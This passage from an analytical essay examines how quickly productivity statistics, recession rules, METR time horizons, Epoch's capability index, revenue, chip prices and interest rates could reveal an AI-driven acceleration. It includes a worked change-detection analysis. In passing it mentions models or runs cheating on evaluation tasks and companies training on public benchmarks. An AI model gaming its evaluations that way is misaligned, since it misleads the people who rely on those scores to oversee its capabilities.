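A test can also find a break that later disappears. Filardo's *Has the Productivity Trend Steepened in the 1990s?*, published in late 1995, reported that standard tests on the conventional data showed a significant break in 1990, with trend growth rising from 1.0% to 1.7%. The evidence weakened after Filardo allowed for the usual rebound from a recession, and almost vanished after the data were corrected. The uncorrected data valued output at 1987 prices, but computers had become about 14% cheaper every year, so the rapid growth in computer output counted for too much. Filardo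 concluded that the trend had not steepened. This was a sound reading of the evidence, but the real acceleration began at about the time it was published. An AI index could have the same flaw as the uncorrected data if it gave too much weight to the tasks on which models improve fastest.

### A faster model and its false alarm

Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, tried to shorten the delay by using more kinds of data. Economic theory implies that output, pay and consumption, each measured per hour of work, grow at the same rate in the long run, so a change that appears in all three is more likely to last. In their model, trend growth is always either 2.9% or 1.3% a year, and they calculate the probability of each.

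Kahn and Rich ran the model on the data available each August. The probability of fast growth rose clearly in 1998, and by 1999 it was almost the same as the estimate made in hindsight. Because the model dates the change to 1997, they concluded that it would have given a first sign within a year and a conclusive one within two. If the change is dated to the end of 1995 instead, the delays are at most about two years longer, and the model still beats the published forecasts.

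Extra data helped here, whereas inflation data had made estimates of the output gap worse. A likely reason is that the model takes the links between the three series and the trend from theory, so it does not have to estimate them. But when Kahn and Rich added share prices, the results became more erratic, even in hindsight.

In mid-2005 the model began to signal a return to slow growth, because pay seemed to be rising more slowly. Statisticians then revised the pay figures upwards, and the signal faded. In November 2006, Kahn and Rich called it a false alarm and put the probability of slow growth below 5%.

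The estimates kept changing after that. Van Norden tracked the model's published probability that growth had been in the slow regime in the first quarter of 2006. It was well under 10% in September 2006, well over 95% by December 2008, and under 60% fifteen months later. Output per hour in private business grew by only 1.1% a year in the 2010s, compared with 3.3% in 1996–2004. The boom had probably ended at about the time of the "false alarm", even though the alarm was based on incorrect pay figures.

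Van Norden also objects that the model treats any speed-up as a return to the growth of the 1960s. That assumption happened to suit the 1990s, but AI has had no earlier fast period that could show us what a faster regime looks like.

### Greenspan in 1996

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, recognised the acceleration in productivity years before most forecasters did. *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010) traces the argument through the transcripts of the Fed's rate-setting committee. In December 1995, Greenspan told the committee that information technology was changing business permanently. The official data did not show it, he said, mainly because "the data are lousy". He offered this as a hypothesis and said nobody could be sure of it for five to ten years.

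Greenspan had reports from companies about how new equipment was affecting them. He also reasoned from accounting that each hour of work had to be producing more, because hourly pay and profit margins were both rising while prices were rising only slowly.

In a study, two Fed economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, found that the official data implied productivity in unincorporated service businesses had been falling by about half a percent a year for two decades, which they thought unlikely. This gave reason to believe that the statistics understated growth, but the study did not find an acceleration.

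The St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026) compares the first published productivity figures with the revised ones. The first figures showed annual productivity growth falling from 3.4% in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4% a year later, but the revised figures show it rising from 1.6% to 2.5% over the same period.

Unemployment had fallen to 5.1% by August 1996 (Tran, 1996, *How the Fed helped the US*). The Fed's staff put the natural rate of unemployment between 5.5% and 6%, which implied that inflation would rise. A substantial minority of the committee wanted higher interest rates. Janet Yellen, then a Fed governor, recalls in *Remembering Greenspan* (2026) that she too found Greenspan's argument hard to follow at first. He persuaded the committee to leave rates alone. Inflation stayed near 3%, and unemployment fell to 4.7% by the end of 1997. The staff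 still cut their estimate of trend productivity growth to 0.9% in February 1997, and did not raise it to 1.9% until March 1999.

The same transcripts show that a policy of trusting business anecdotes over official figures would have failed at least twice before it succeeded, although this episode is often told as a triumph of judgement over data. In the 1980s, several committee members argued that computers were about to raise productivity and that the statistics missed gains in services. The staff kept their estimate of productivity growth at about 1.25%, and growth for the decade turned out to be 1.4%. In March 1993, Greenspan himself said that productivity was picking up substantially and that he suspected the change was real. Growth that year was 0.5% in the revised data.

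Some of the reasoning was also doubtful. Greenspan argued in 1996 that workers who feared for their jobs were not pressing for higher pay, but he dropped that explanation in 1999. The American Prospect points out a gap in the usual account: if the statistics understated productivity growth, they also understated economic growth, so the economy was no further below its potential than people thought. The real question was how far unemployment could fall before inflation rose.

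Luck also helped. *U.S. Monetary Policy During the 1990s* (Mankiw, 2001) attributes much of the decade's good performance to supply conditions, including favourable food and energy prices. Greenspan was right about productivity for reasons he could state at the time, so his call was more than a lucky guess, but one success can't show that his method is reliable.

Greenspan was also taking a fairly small risk. The Fed only held rates steady in 1996, and it raised them by a quarter of a point in March 1997. According to the St. Louis Fed, the interest rate after inflation rose to around 3% that year, so policy remained fairly tight. If Greenspan had been wrong, the Fed could have raised rates a few months late.

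### How long it takes to declare a recession

Recessions are easier to recognise than changes in trend growth because output and employment fall. Even so, official announcements come late. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when US recessions begin and end.

| Recession | Start announced | Delay | End announced | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
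| July 1990 – March 1991 | April 1991 | 9 months | December 1992 | 21 months |
| March 2001 – November 2001 | November 2001 | 8 months | July 2003 | 20 months |
| December 2007 – June 2009 | December 2008 | 12 months | September 2010 | 15 months |
| February 2020 – April 2020 | June 2020 | 4 months | July 2021 | 15 months |

In three of the four cases, the recession was over or in its last month when the committee announced that it had begun. The committee waits so that revised data will not force it to change a date. It takes longer to announce endings than beginnings, partly because output can recover well before employment does. *Okun's Law and Productivity Innovations* gives this as one reason the committee did not declare the 2001 recession over until July 2003.

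In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a faster rule, which governments could use to send households money automatically at the start of a recession. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous twelve months. Each month's unemployment rate is published early the next month, and later revisions are usually small. The rule would have signalled a recession in the spring of 2008, more than six months before the NBER announced one. In 2020 it would have been about a month ahead of the NBER.

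A rule that signals recessions early can give false alarms. The Sahm rule gave a signal in the summer of 2024, when unemployment reached 4.3%, but no recession followed. Sahm had cautioned that immigration was enlarging the workforce, which can raise unemployment even when firms are not laying people off. A false alarm might be worth risking for several months' warning if the response is a temporary payment, but not if the response is hard to reverse. Sahm could choose the half-point threshold by looking at many past recessions, but anyone designing a similar rule for AI has very few past changes of pace to learn from.

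### US productivity in 2026

The latest US productivity figures have revived the argument of the 1990s. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), while forecasters had expected 2.8% (24/7 Wall St., *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts*, 2026). The second-quarter figure was 1.4% when it was first published in August, but had risen to 2.1% by November. That revision of 0.7 percentage points is half the size of the 1990s shift, which economists took years to recognise.

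A single quarter's productivity growth is very weak evidence of the trend. Kahn and Rich found that annualised growth was above 5% or below zero in 43% of quarters between 1947 and 2006. Growth over a full year is more informative, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports 2.1% for the year to the third quarter. That is faster than in the slow periods after 1973 and in the 2010s, but much slower than in the booms.

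People who see an AI effect can cite the St. Louis Fed's report that productivity seems to have risen in occupations where AI use has become more common, and that companies expect large gains. They can also argue that official statistics may be missing the benefits of a new technology, as they did in 1996. But the St. Louis Fed describes the effect on total productivity as unclear so far. The November figures did not include an explanation of what had driven them, and manufacturing productivity rose by only 0.3%. People also complained that the statistics were missing benefits in the 1980s, when no boom was under way, which weakens the comparison with 1996.

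Productivity data would quickly reveal a takeoff as fast as the one Christiano describes, in which world output grows by about 19% a year. They are much less useful for detecting the early stages, when AI might add one or two percentage points to growth. They also depend on how fast firms adopt AI, as well as on what it can do. If forecasters started with an estimate of 1.5% for trend productivity growth and revised it at the same pace as in the 1990s, a year of 2.1% growth would raise their estimate to just under 1.6%. If growth then rose to 3% and stayed there, their estimate would not pass 2% until the end of the decade.

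## What each AI indicator measures, how late it comes and how it is revised

Productivity statistics reflect AI only after firms have adopted it. Earlier signals come from tests of the models, from indexes that combine many tests, and from prices and company accounts.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's headline time horizons are for a 50% success rate, so a horizon of 12 hours means that an AI agent is expected to complete about half of the tasks that take people 12 hours. Agents usually take much less time than people do on the tasks they complete.

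As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. A model then attempts each task six or eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

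probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, that probability is 50%. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. The model then has a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task, 50% for a 12-hour task and 40% for a 24-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is about 1.2 hours. Because the curve is shallow, small errors in the success rate cause large errors in the horizon. If the model's true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, its time horizon would be nearly 24 hours.

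The published intervals are therefore wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, the estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. At the pace METR measured for models since 2023, that interval covers nine months of progress. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, because all the models attempt the same tasks and share many of the errors.

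Running each model more times would not narrow the intervals much. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so the result depends heavily on which tasks are in the set. More tasks would help, but long ones are expensive to time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the lengths of 29% of the 228 tasks are based on an expert's estimate, because too few people completed them or nobody could obtain a valid time. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR has timed people on only five.

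Nguyen and Fithian also tested whether difficulty for AI rises with task length at a constant rate, as it does in METR's formula. They let difficulty vary freely with length and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this range between 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7's was about an hour. Some of the rapid growth in those two years may have come from the measuring scale rather than from gains in ability, though Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons grew exponentially.

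### Two revisions in five weeks

In January 2026, METR replaced its original task set with version 1.1 (METR, 2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on, and amended another 53. It also changed the software that runs the tests. Nearly all the new estimates for individual models were within the old confidence intervals, but the trend changed noticeably.

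| | Original version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revision lowered estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same partly because METR did not retest the oldest models and reused their original scores. The pace since 2024 rose from 1.8 to 2.2 times the long-run pace, so the evidence for a change of regime became stronger even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, in which case the two versions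 measure slightly different things.

Five weeks later METR corrected a mistake that had made the trend look too steep. Its fitting procedure had included a term that made every fitted curve too shallow, which raised the horizon estimates for strong models and lowered them for weak ones. Removing the term cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

After finding this mistake, METR (2026) examined how much other reasonable choices would matter. The table gives their effect on recent models, along with one result from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026).

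| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, little change for most others |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | About 30% lower, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |
| Treat no task as longer than eight hours | 10–15% lower |
| Take account of people's failed attempts | 28–47% higher |

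The choice of curve matters because models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. As a result, doing better on easy tasks can shorten a model's estimated horizon. If Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9.

A company could cheat by training its models on the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not. METR attributes the difference to the small number of tasks, because most of it came from a few machine-learning tasks of a kind Opus 4.6 is generally good at. METR also checks successful runs for cheating, automatically and by hand, before it publishes a score.

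The doubling time is much less sensitive to these choices than the horizons are. ErnestScribbler found that it moved by less than 10% in every variation, even though a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope, but one that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would look too short and progress too slow, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this. Changing the tasks altered the doubling time by a fifth, so another version of the test is the greater risk for anyone relying on the trend.

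### The ceiling of the task set

No task in version 1.1 takes a person more than 30 hours. Once a model passes nearly all of them, the results show only that its horizon is long. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In October, according to Nguyen and Fithian, Mythos was still the last point on the chart. A horizon that doubled every 89 days would have more than tripled in that time. The New York Fed's estimates of the neutral interest rate also became unavailable during the pandemic, when the economy was changing fastest.

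METR updated the chart on 20 November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

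Longer tasks raise the limit on what can be measured, but they are harder to time and grade. METR typically uses about four human attempts per task, so timing one 100-hour task takes 400 hours of skilled work, and timing 31 of them would take one person about six years. The times can be estimated instead, but METR's analysis of its earlier estimates suggests that only 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. Open-ended tasks also need human graders, who may disagree with each other or change their standards over time.

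METR has also proposed a measure based on money instead of time. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which spending on people starts to improve a measurable result more than spending the same amount on AI. Unlike pass-or-fail marking, its continuous scores show how close a model came to succeeding. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that a 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour. It then let AI agents spend more than $10,000 on the same problem and found expenditure horizons of between zero and $3,000. This measure also has a ceiling, because it would be undefined once AI was the better buy at every budget.

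Time horizons can also rise faster than performance on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. For the same models, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

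METR had warned that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, so a large difference in level is unsurprising. The slower growth matters more for judging the pace of takeoff. It might mean that progress on well-defined tasks carries over poorly to research, but staff may also have given better models harder work, which would hold the success rate down. METR avoids that problem by using a fixed set of tasks.

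### How ECI puts many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round the ceiling of any single test by linking many tests together. It combines 41 benchmarks using item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, and relates them by a curve much like METR's:

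expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

The slope α differs between benchmarks. When it is steep, a small gain in capability takes models from failing most of the test to passing most of it, so the benchmark soon stops being useful.

Suppose model A scores 50% on an old test and model B scores 95%. On a new test, B scores 20% and C scores 70%. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, B is 29 points above A on the index and C is 22 points above B. C is therefore 51 or 52 points above A, even though A and C never took the same test.

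The links are least reliable when a test is nearly saturated. If B had scored 97% on the old test instead of 95%, its lead over A would have been 35 points. A few wrongly marked questions could change the score by that much, and the error would carry over to every later score that depends on the link. ECI reduces this risk by using many overlapping benchmarks, but it needs several results for each new model to place it accurately.

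New results can also change the scores of old models, because Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. Epoch AI sometimes changes its scoring rules too. Aigazine reports that it stopped scoring each configuration of a model separately and began using the model's best result across all settings. The best of many attempts tends to be higher than the best of a few, so if newer models have more settings, the change would raise their scores more and make progress look faster.

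A company can raise its score by training for the kinds of test in the index. Newer and harder benchmarks delay saturation but don't prevent such training. The choice of benchmarks also affects which improvements count as progress.

### Why a point on the scale has no natural size

Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number". It set the scale by arbitrarily fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI could double every capability and difficulty, halve every slope, and predict the same benchmark scores.

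Benchmark scores show which model is better more reliably than how much better it is, because the spacing between models depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose four models, released a year apart, score 110, 120, 130 and 140, which looks like steady growth. If every ten points correspond to a doubling of what people care about, such as the value of the work a model can do, the same models stand at 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is the same ranking but accelerating growth. Doubling all the scores, by contrast, would be harmless, since steady growth would still look steady.

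A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a gentle curve or the reverse, so the shape of an index alone can't establish that growth is self-accelerating. But it can't create or remove a sharp bend, so if the pace suddenly doubled in one month, any smooth scale would show a jump in pace that month. Ho and colleagues (2025), who developed the method behind ECI, say in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that it can detect rapid accelerations. That claim is more secure for a sudden change of pace than for a gradual one. With only a few noisy points a year, though, even a sharp bend can look gradual.

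Time horizons have more meaningful units than ECI because they are measured in human working time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that ECI gives up this advantage to combine many benchmarks. But their finding about tasks of 2 to 30 minutes shows that familiar units don't guarantee equal steps either.

### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method to build its own index (AECI), adding tests that it does not publish. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so a score of 150 on AECI is not equivalent to 150 on ECI, and a ten-point gain on one may not be equivalent to a ten-point gain on the other.

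AECI has an advantage for judging the current pace because Anthropic can score models before it releases them and write harder tests when the old ones saturate. But outsiders have to trust Anthropic's choice of tests, and they can't check whether the company trained its models to do well on them. Even if it intends no deception, a company that builds both the models and the tests may improve fastest at what it has chosen to measure.

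### What unreleased models change

Public indicators describe models that companies have released. METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in the figure, so a model it has already tested may be missing from its chart. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some models. In the summer of 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

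Leaving out unreleased models can change the answer as well as delay it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's study of Anthropic, notes that the public AECI scores alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Including Anthropic's internal models makes that explanation less plausible and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times the earlier pace to about 1.9.

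The extra points are few, and outsiders have them only because Anthropic let METR publish them. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader redrew the chart in several ways and concluded that a large jump at Mythos followed by a more moderate change of slope also fits well. dprkay noticed that two of the internal models share dates with public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. This compares models with the same date, which are probably versions of the same underlying model, so it does not show how far Anthropic's best unreleased model was ahead of its best public one.

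That lead matters most when it changes, because the public index then shows the wrong growth rate. Suppose capability inside a company gains 20 points a year, and the company always releases models two months after finishing them. The public index is two months late but also gains 20 points a year. If the company becomes more cautious and the delay grows to eight months over a year, the public index gains only 10 points that year. If the delay instead shrinks from eight months to two over a year, the index gains 30. A company that starts releasing models sooner could therefore make progress appear to accelerate, and one that starts holding back dangerous models could hide a real acceleration.

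Companies may also get more out of a model than the public can. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that they run their models with vastly more computing power than outsiders use. Internal scores are also delayed. METR points out that capability gains are visible only after a developer has built them into a model, so better research methods appear in the scores months after researchers start using them.

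### Revenue and computing prices

AI companies' revenue is evidence of what customers will pay for, so it is hard to raise by training models for a test. Companies often announce an annualised figure, usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. One good month can inflate this figure, and outsiders usually can't check it. Anthropic's recent stock-market listing should help, since listed companies have to publish regular accounts.

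However, revenue is a poor guide to the growth regime. If a company halves its price and customers use twice as much AI, its revenue stays the same. Revenue also grows when existing technology reaches new customers, and early adoption of a useful product often looks exponential even if the product has stopped improving. A shortage of computing power can hold revenue down while capability rises, and a supplier can inflate its revenue by investing in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Above all, a company earns nothing directly from a model it uses only for its own research.

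The price of computing power indicates more directly whether AI can replace skilled labour. If an AI running on a chip that rents for $2 an hour could do work that a person does for $50 an hour, firms would want many more chips and bid up the rent. The most informative price is the rent of an older chip, because it normally falls as better chips arrive. A lasting rise would suggest that demand for AI work was growing faster than the supply of computing power.

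Chip rental prices are available quickly and don't need revising. But they also rise when factories can't make enough chips or data centres can't get electricity, and they fall when a lot of new capacity opens. Companies that own their chips or rent them on long contracts hardly use the daily market, so its prices may reflect only a small part of total chip use.

### Interest rates as a forecast

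Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish propose a more forward-looking signal in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. Either belief would make borrowing more expensive, so real interest rates should rise ahead of a takeoff whether investors expect it to go well or badly. Share prices are more ambiguous, because faster growth raises future profits while higher interest rates reduce what those profits are worth today. In a standard growth model:

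real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + annual risk of extinction

The constant γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 19% a year, enough for output to double in four years, adds 17 percentage points to the real interest rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument in 2023, when long-term real rates were far below what such growth would imply, and inferred that investors did not expect transformative AI in the next few decades.

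Rates respond far less if investors think takeoff is possible but unlikely. Suppose they see a 10% chance that, by the time a bond pays out, they will be dead or so rich that the money is worth almost nothing to them. They will then pay up to 10% less for the bond. More generally, if p is the probability and T is the number of years until the bond pays out, its annual yield can rise by at most −ln(1 − p)/T.

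| Chance of takeoff before the bond pays out | Largest rise in a 10-year yield | Largest rise in a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A low ten-year real yield is good evidence that investors don't think a takeoff within ten years is likely, but very little evidence about whether they see a 10% chance of one over thirty years. Government borrowing or a surge in investment could easily move yields by a third of a percentage point, and Laubach and Williams's estimates of the neutral rate had an average standard error of two percentage points.

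Bond yields are available daily and are not revised. But investors have to rely largely on public information, and Cho and Williams found that bond prices added nothing to existing models' forecasts of real rates. A rise in yields would be hard to attribute to AI, and if yields did not rise, that would show only that investors were not expecting a takeoff.

### Nordhaus's tests and why output comes late

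In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that improvements in computing could make economic growth accelerate without limit. Whether growth can do this depends on how easily information technology can replace other things. If it can't do so easily, the parts of the economy that improve slowly will hold back the rest.

One set of tests concerns what people buy. Suppose information products are 10% of spending and their price halves relative to everything else. Their share of spending rises to 18% if people readily substitute them for other goods (an elasticity of substitution of 2), but falls to 7% if people substitute reluctantly (an elasticity of 0.5), even though the products have improved greatly. Rapid progress in one sector comes to dominate the economy only in the first case.

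Other tests concern production. If machines can replace workers, the share of income that goes to owners of capital should rise, capital should grow faster than output, and productivity growth should keep increasing. Most of Nordhaus's tests were negative, and the measures in the positive tests were changing so slowly that a singularity would still have been many decades away.

The US productivity figures for 2026 give little reason to reverse that verdict, because one year of moderate growth can't show that growth is still rising. The tests are still useful because they address whether acceleration can spread through the whole economy, which no AI benchmark measures. But their results come late, because income shares and capital stocks change slowly and statisticians revise the figures for years.

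Total output is a late indicator because a sector's contribution to growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its own growth rate, so a small sector adds little even when it grows fast. Suppose AI accounts for 0.01% of output and triples every year. It adds only 0.02 percentage points to growth in the first year, and takes more than four years to reach 1% of output, when it adds about two points a year. For more than three of those years, its contribution is smaller than the 0.7-point revision statisticians made to US productivity growth for a single quarter of 2026.

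The feedback that matters most for takeoff, AI speeding up AI research, would be especially hard to see in these figures. When a company does research for its own use, statisticians generally value it at what it costs. If AI makes a laboratory's researchers twice as productive and the laboratory's spending stays the same, measured output does not rise until someone buys products based on the results.

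### The indicators compared

| Indicator | Delay | Noise and revision | Saturation and gaming | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Time until release, plus at least one or two weeks of testing; METR skips some models | Often uncertain by a factor of two each way; a new task set cut the doubling time by a fifth | Unreliable above 16 hours in version 1.1; companies could train on public tasks | Whether the pace on well-defined tasks has changed |
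| ECI | Time until release, plus time to gather several benchmark results | New data and new rules can change past scores | New benchmarks raise the ceiling; companies can train for familiar kinds of test | Whether the pace across many tests has changed sharply |
| AECI | Short inside Anthropic; outsiders wait for disclosure | Few internal points; outsiders can't check most of the tests | Anthropic can add harder tests but also chooses them | Whether a jump at release was part of a lasting change of pace |
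| AI company revenue | Time until release and adoption | Single months can mislead; regular accounts are more reliable | No fixed ceiling; circular deals can inflate it | Whether customers find AI useful; weak evidence on the growth regime |
| Computing prices | Days, but only for chips on the open market | Supply shortages move prices; no revision | No fixed ceiling | Whether demand for AI work is outgrowing the supply of computing power |
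| Real interest rates | None in publication; could rise before takeoff | Many other causes; no revision | Hard to manipulate, but insensitive to small probabilities | Whether investors expect a takeoff |
| Nordhaus's tests | Years | Slow-moving data with long revisions | Little risk of gaming | Whether acceleration could spread through the economy |
| Total output | Years, until AI is a large enough share of the economy | Revisions can exceed AI's early contribution | Little risk of gaming | Whether a takeoff has already transformed the economy |

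## Working out how long a speed-up takes to show in the data

Even a good indicator needs several readings before anyone can tell a new pace from noise. Statisticians call the problem of spotting such a change sequential, or quickest, change detection. Readings arrive one at a time, their pattern may change at an unknown date, and the observer wants to declare the change as soon as possible without too many false alarms. The detection delay is the time between the change and the point when there is enough evidence to declare it.

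### Adding up the evidence

Let X be the amount by which a reading exceeds what the old regime predicts, measured in standard errors. Under the old regime X averages 0, and under a suspected new one it averages 1. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a given reading is under the new regime than under the old. If the errors follow a normal distribution, its logarithm is:

log-likelihood ratio = X − ½

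A reading of 1.4 scores 0.9, which means it is e^0.9, or about 2.5, times as probable under the new regime as under the old one. A reading of 0.2 scores −0.3, so it slightly favours the old regime. Because the scores are logarithms, the observer can add them across independent readings.

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace the first change-detection methods to factory quality control. Walter Shewhart's chart raises an alarm when a single measurement falls outside set limits. It ignores earlier measurements, so it is slow to find small changes. Anyone who declares an acceleration after one impressive model is likewise judging from a single measurement.

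In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum procedure, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total W:

new W = old W + X − ½, or 0 if that is negative

The alarm sounds when W reaches a chosen threshold. Resetting negative totals to zero keeps a long quiet period from building up a large deficit that later evidence of a change would first have to cancel.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
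| X | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| X − ½ | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

None of these readings is two standard errors above the old average, so a Shewhart chart with that limit would not signal a change. CUSUM with a threshold of 3 signals one at the eighth reading. W was last at zero after the second reading, so the best estimate is that the change came just before the third.

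A threshold of 2 would have raised the alarm two readings earlier, but lower thresholds cause more false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate this with a series whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500. A threshold of 2 detected the change 60 readings later, while a threshold of 1 gave a false alarm at reading 112. When false alarms are rare, the average delay is roughly:

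delay = ln(average number of readings between false alarms) / D

D, the average log-likelihood ratio per reading after the change, is ½ in the example above. Allowing one false alarm per 100 readings gives a delay of about 9 readings, and allowing one per 1,000 gives about 14. If the change is half as large, D falls to a quarter and the delay is four times as long.

Gary Lorden and George Moustakides later proved that no other procedure with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter average delay in the worst case. Their proof assumes that the readings are independent and that their behaviour before and after the change is known. Under those conditions, observers need better data or other information to shorten that delay without more false alarms.

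### When the doubling time falls from seven months to four

A speed-up is harder to see at first than a sudden jump in level, because the gap between the old trend and the new one starts at zero. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that time horizons had been doubling every seven months, and possibly every four months in 2024. Suppose such a change happens on a known date, the old trend is known exactly, and a new measurement arrives every two months.

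Each reading has a standard error of about 0.6 doublings. This is close to the precision of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, where the upper limit of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the estimate. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about two standard errors.

In two months capability grows by 2/4 = 0.50 doublings at the new pace and 2/7 = 0.29 at the old one. The gap therefore widens by 0.214 doublings with every reading. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, show how to combine readings in this situation. Later readings get more weight because the gap is larger by then, and after n readings the expected signal, in standard errors, is:

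signal = (0.214 / 0.6) × √(1² + 2² + … + n²)

At the usual 5% significance level, the measured signal must exceed 1.96 standard errors. Noise can push it up or down, so for an 80% chance of detection (80% power), the expected signal must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

| Readings | Months | Growth at the new pace | Growth at the old pace | Expected signal | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
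| 2 | 4 | 2.0-fold | 1.5-fold | 0.80 | 13% |
| 3 | 6 | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.34 | 27% |
| 4 | 8 | 4.0-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.96 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 5.7-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.65 | 75% |
| 6 | 12 | 8.0-fold | 3.3-fold | 3.41 | 93% |

Detection takes about six readings, or a year. By then capability has grown 8-fold instead of 3.3-fold.

The sixth reading supplies 36/91, or about 40%, of the total evidence, and the first supplies about 1%. Losing the latest readings therefore removes the most evidence, and those are the readings that are lost when models reach the ceiling of a test.

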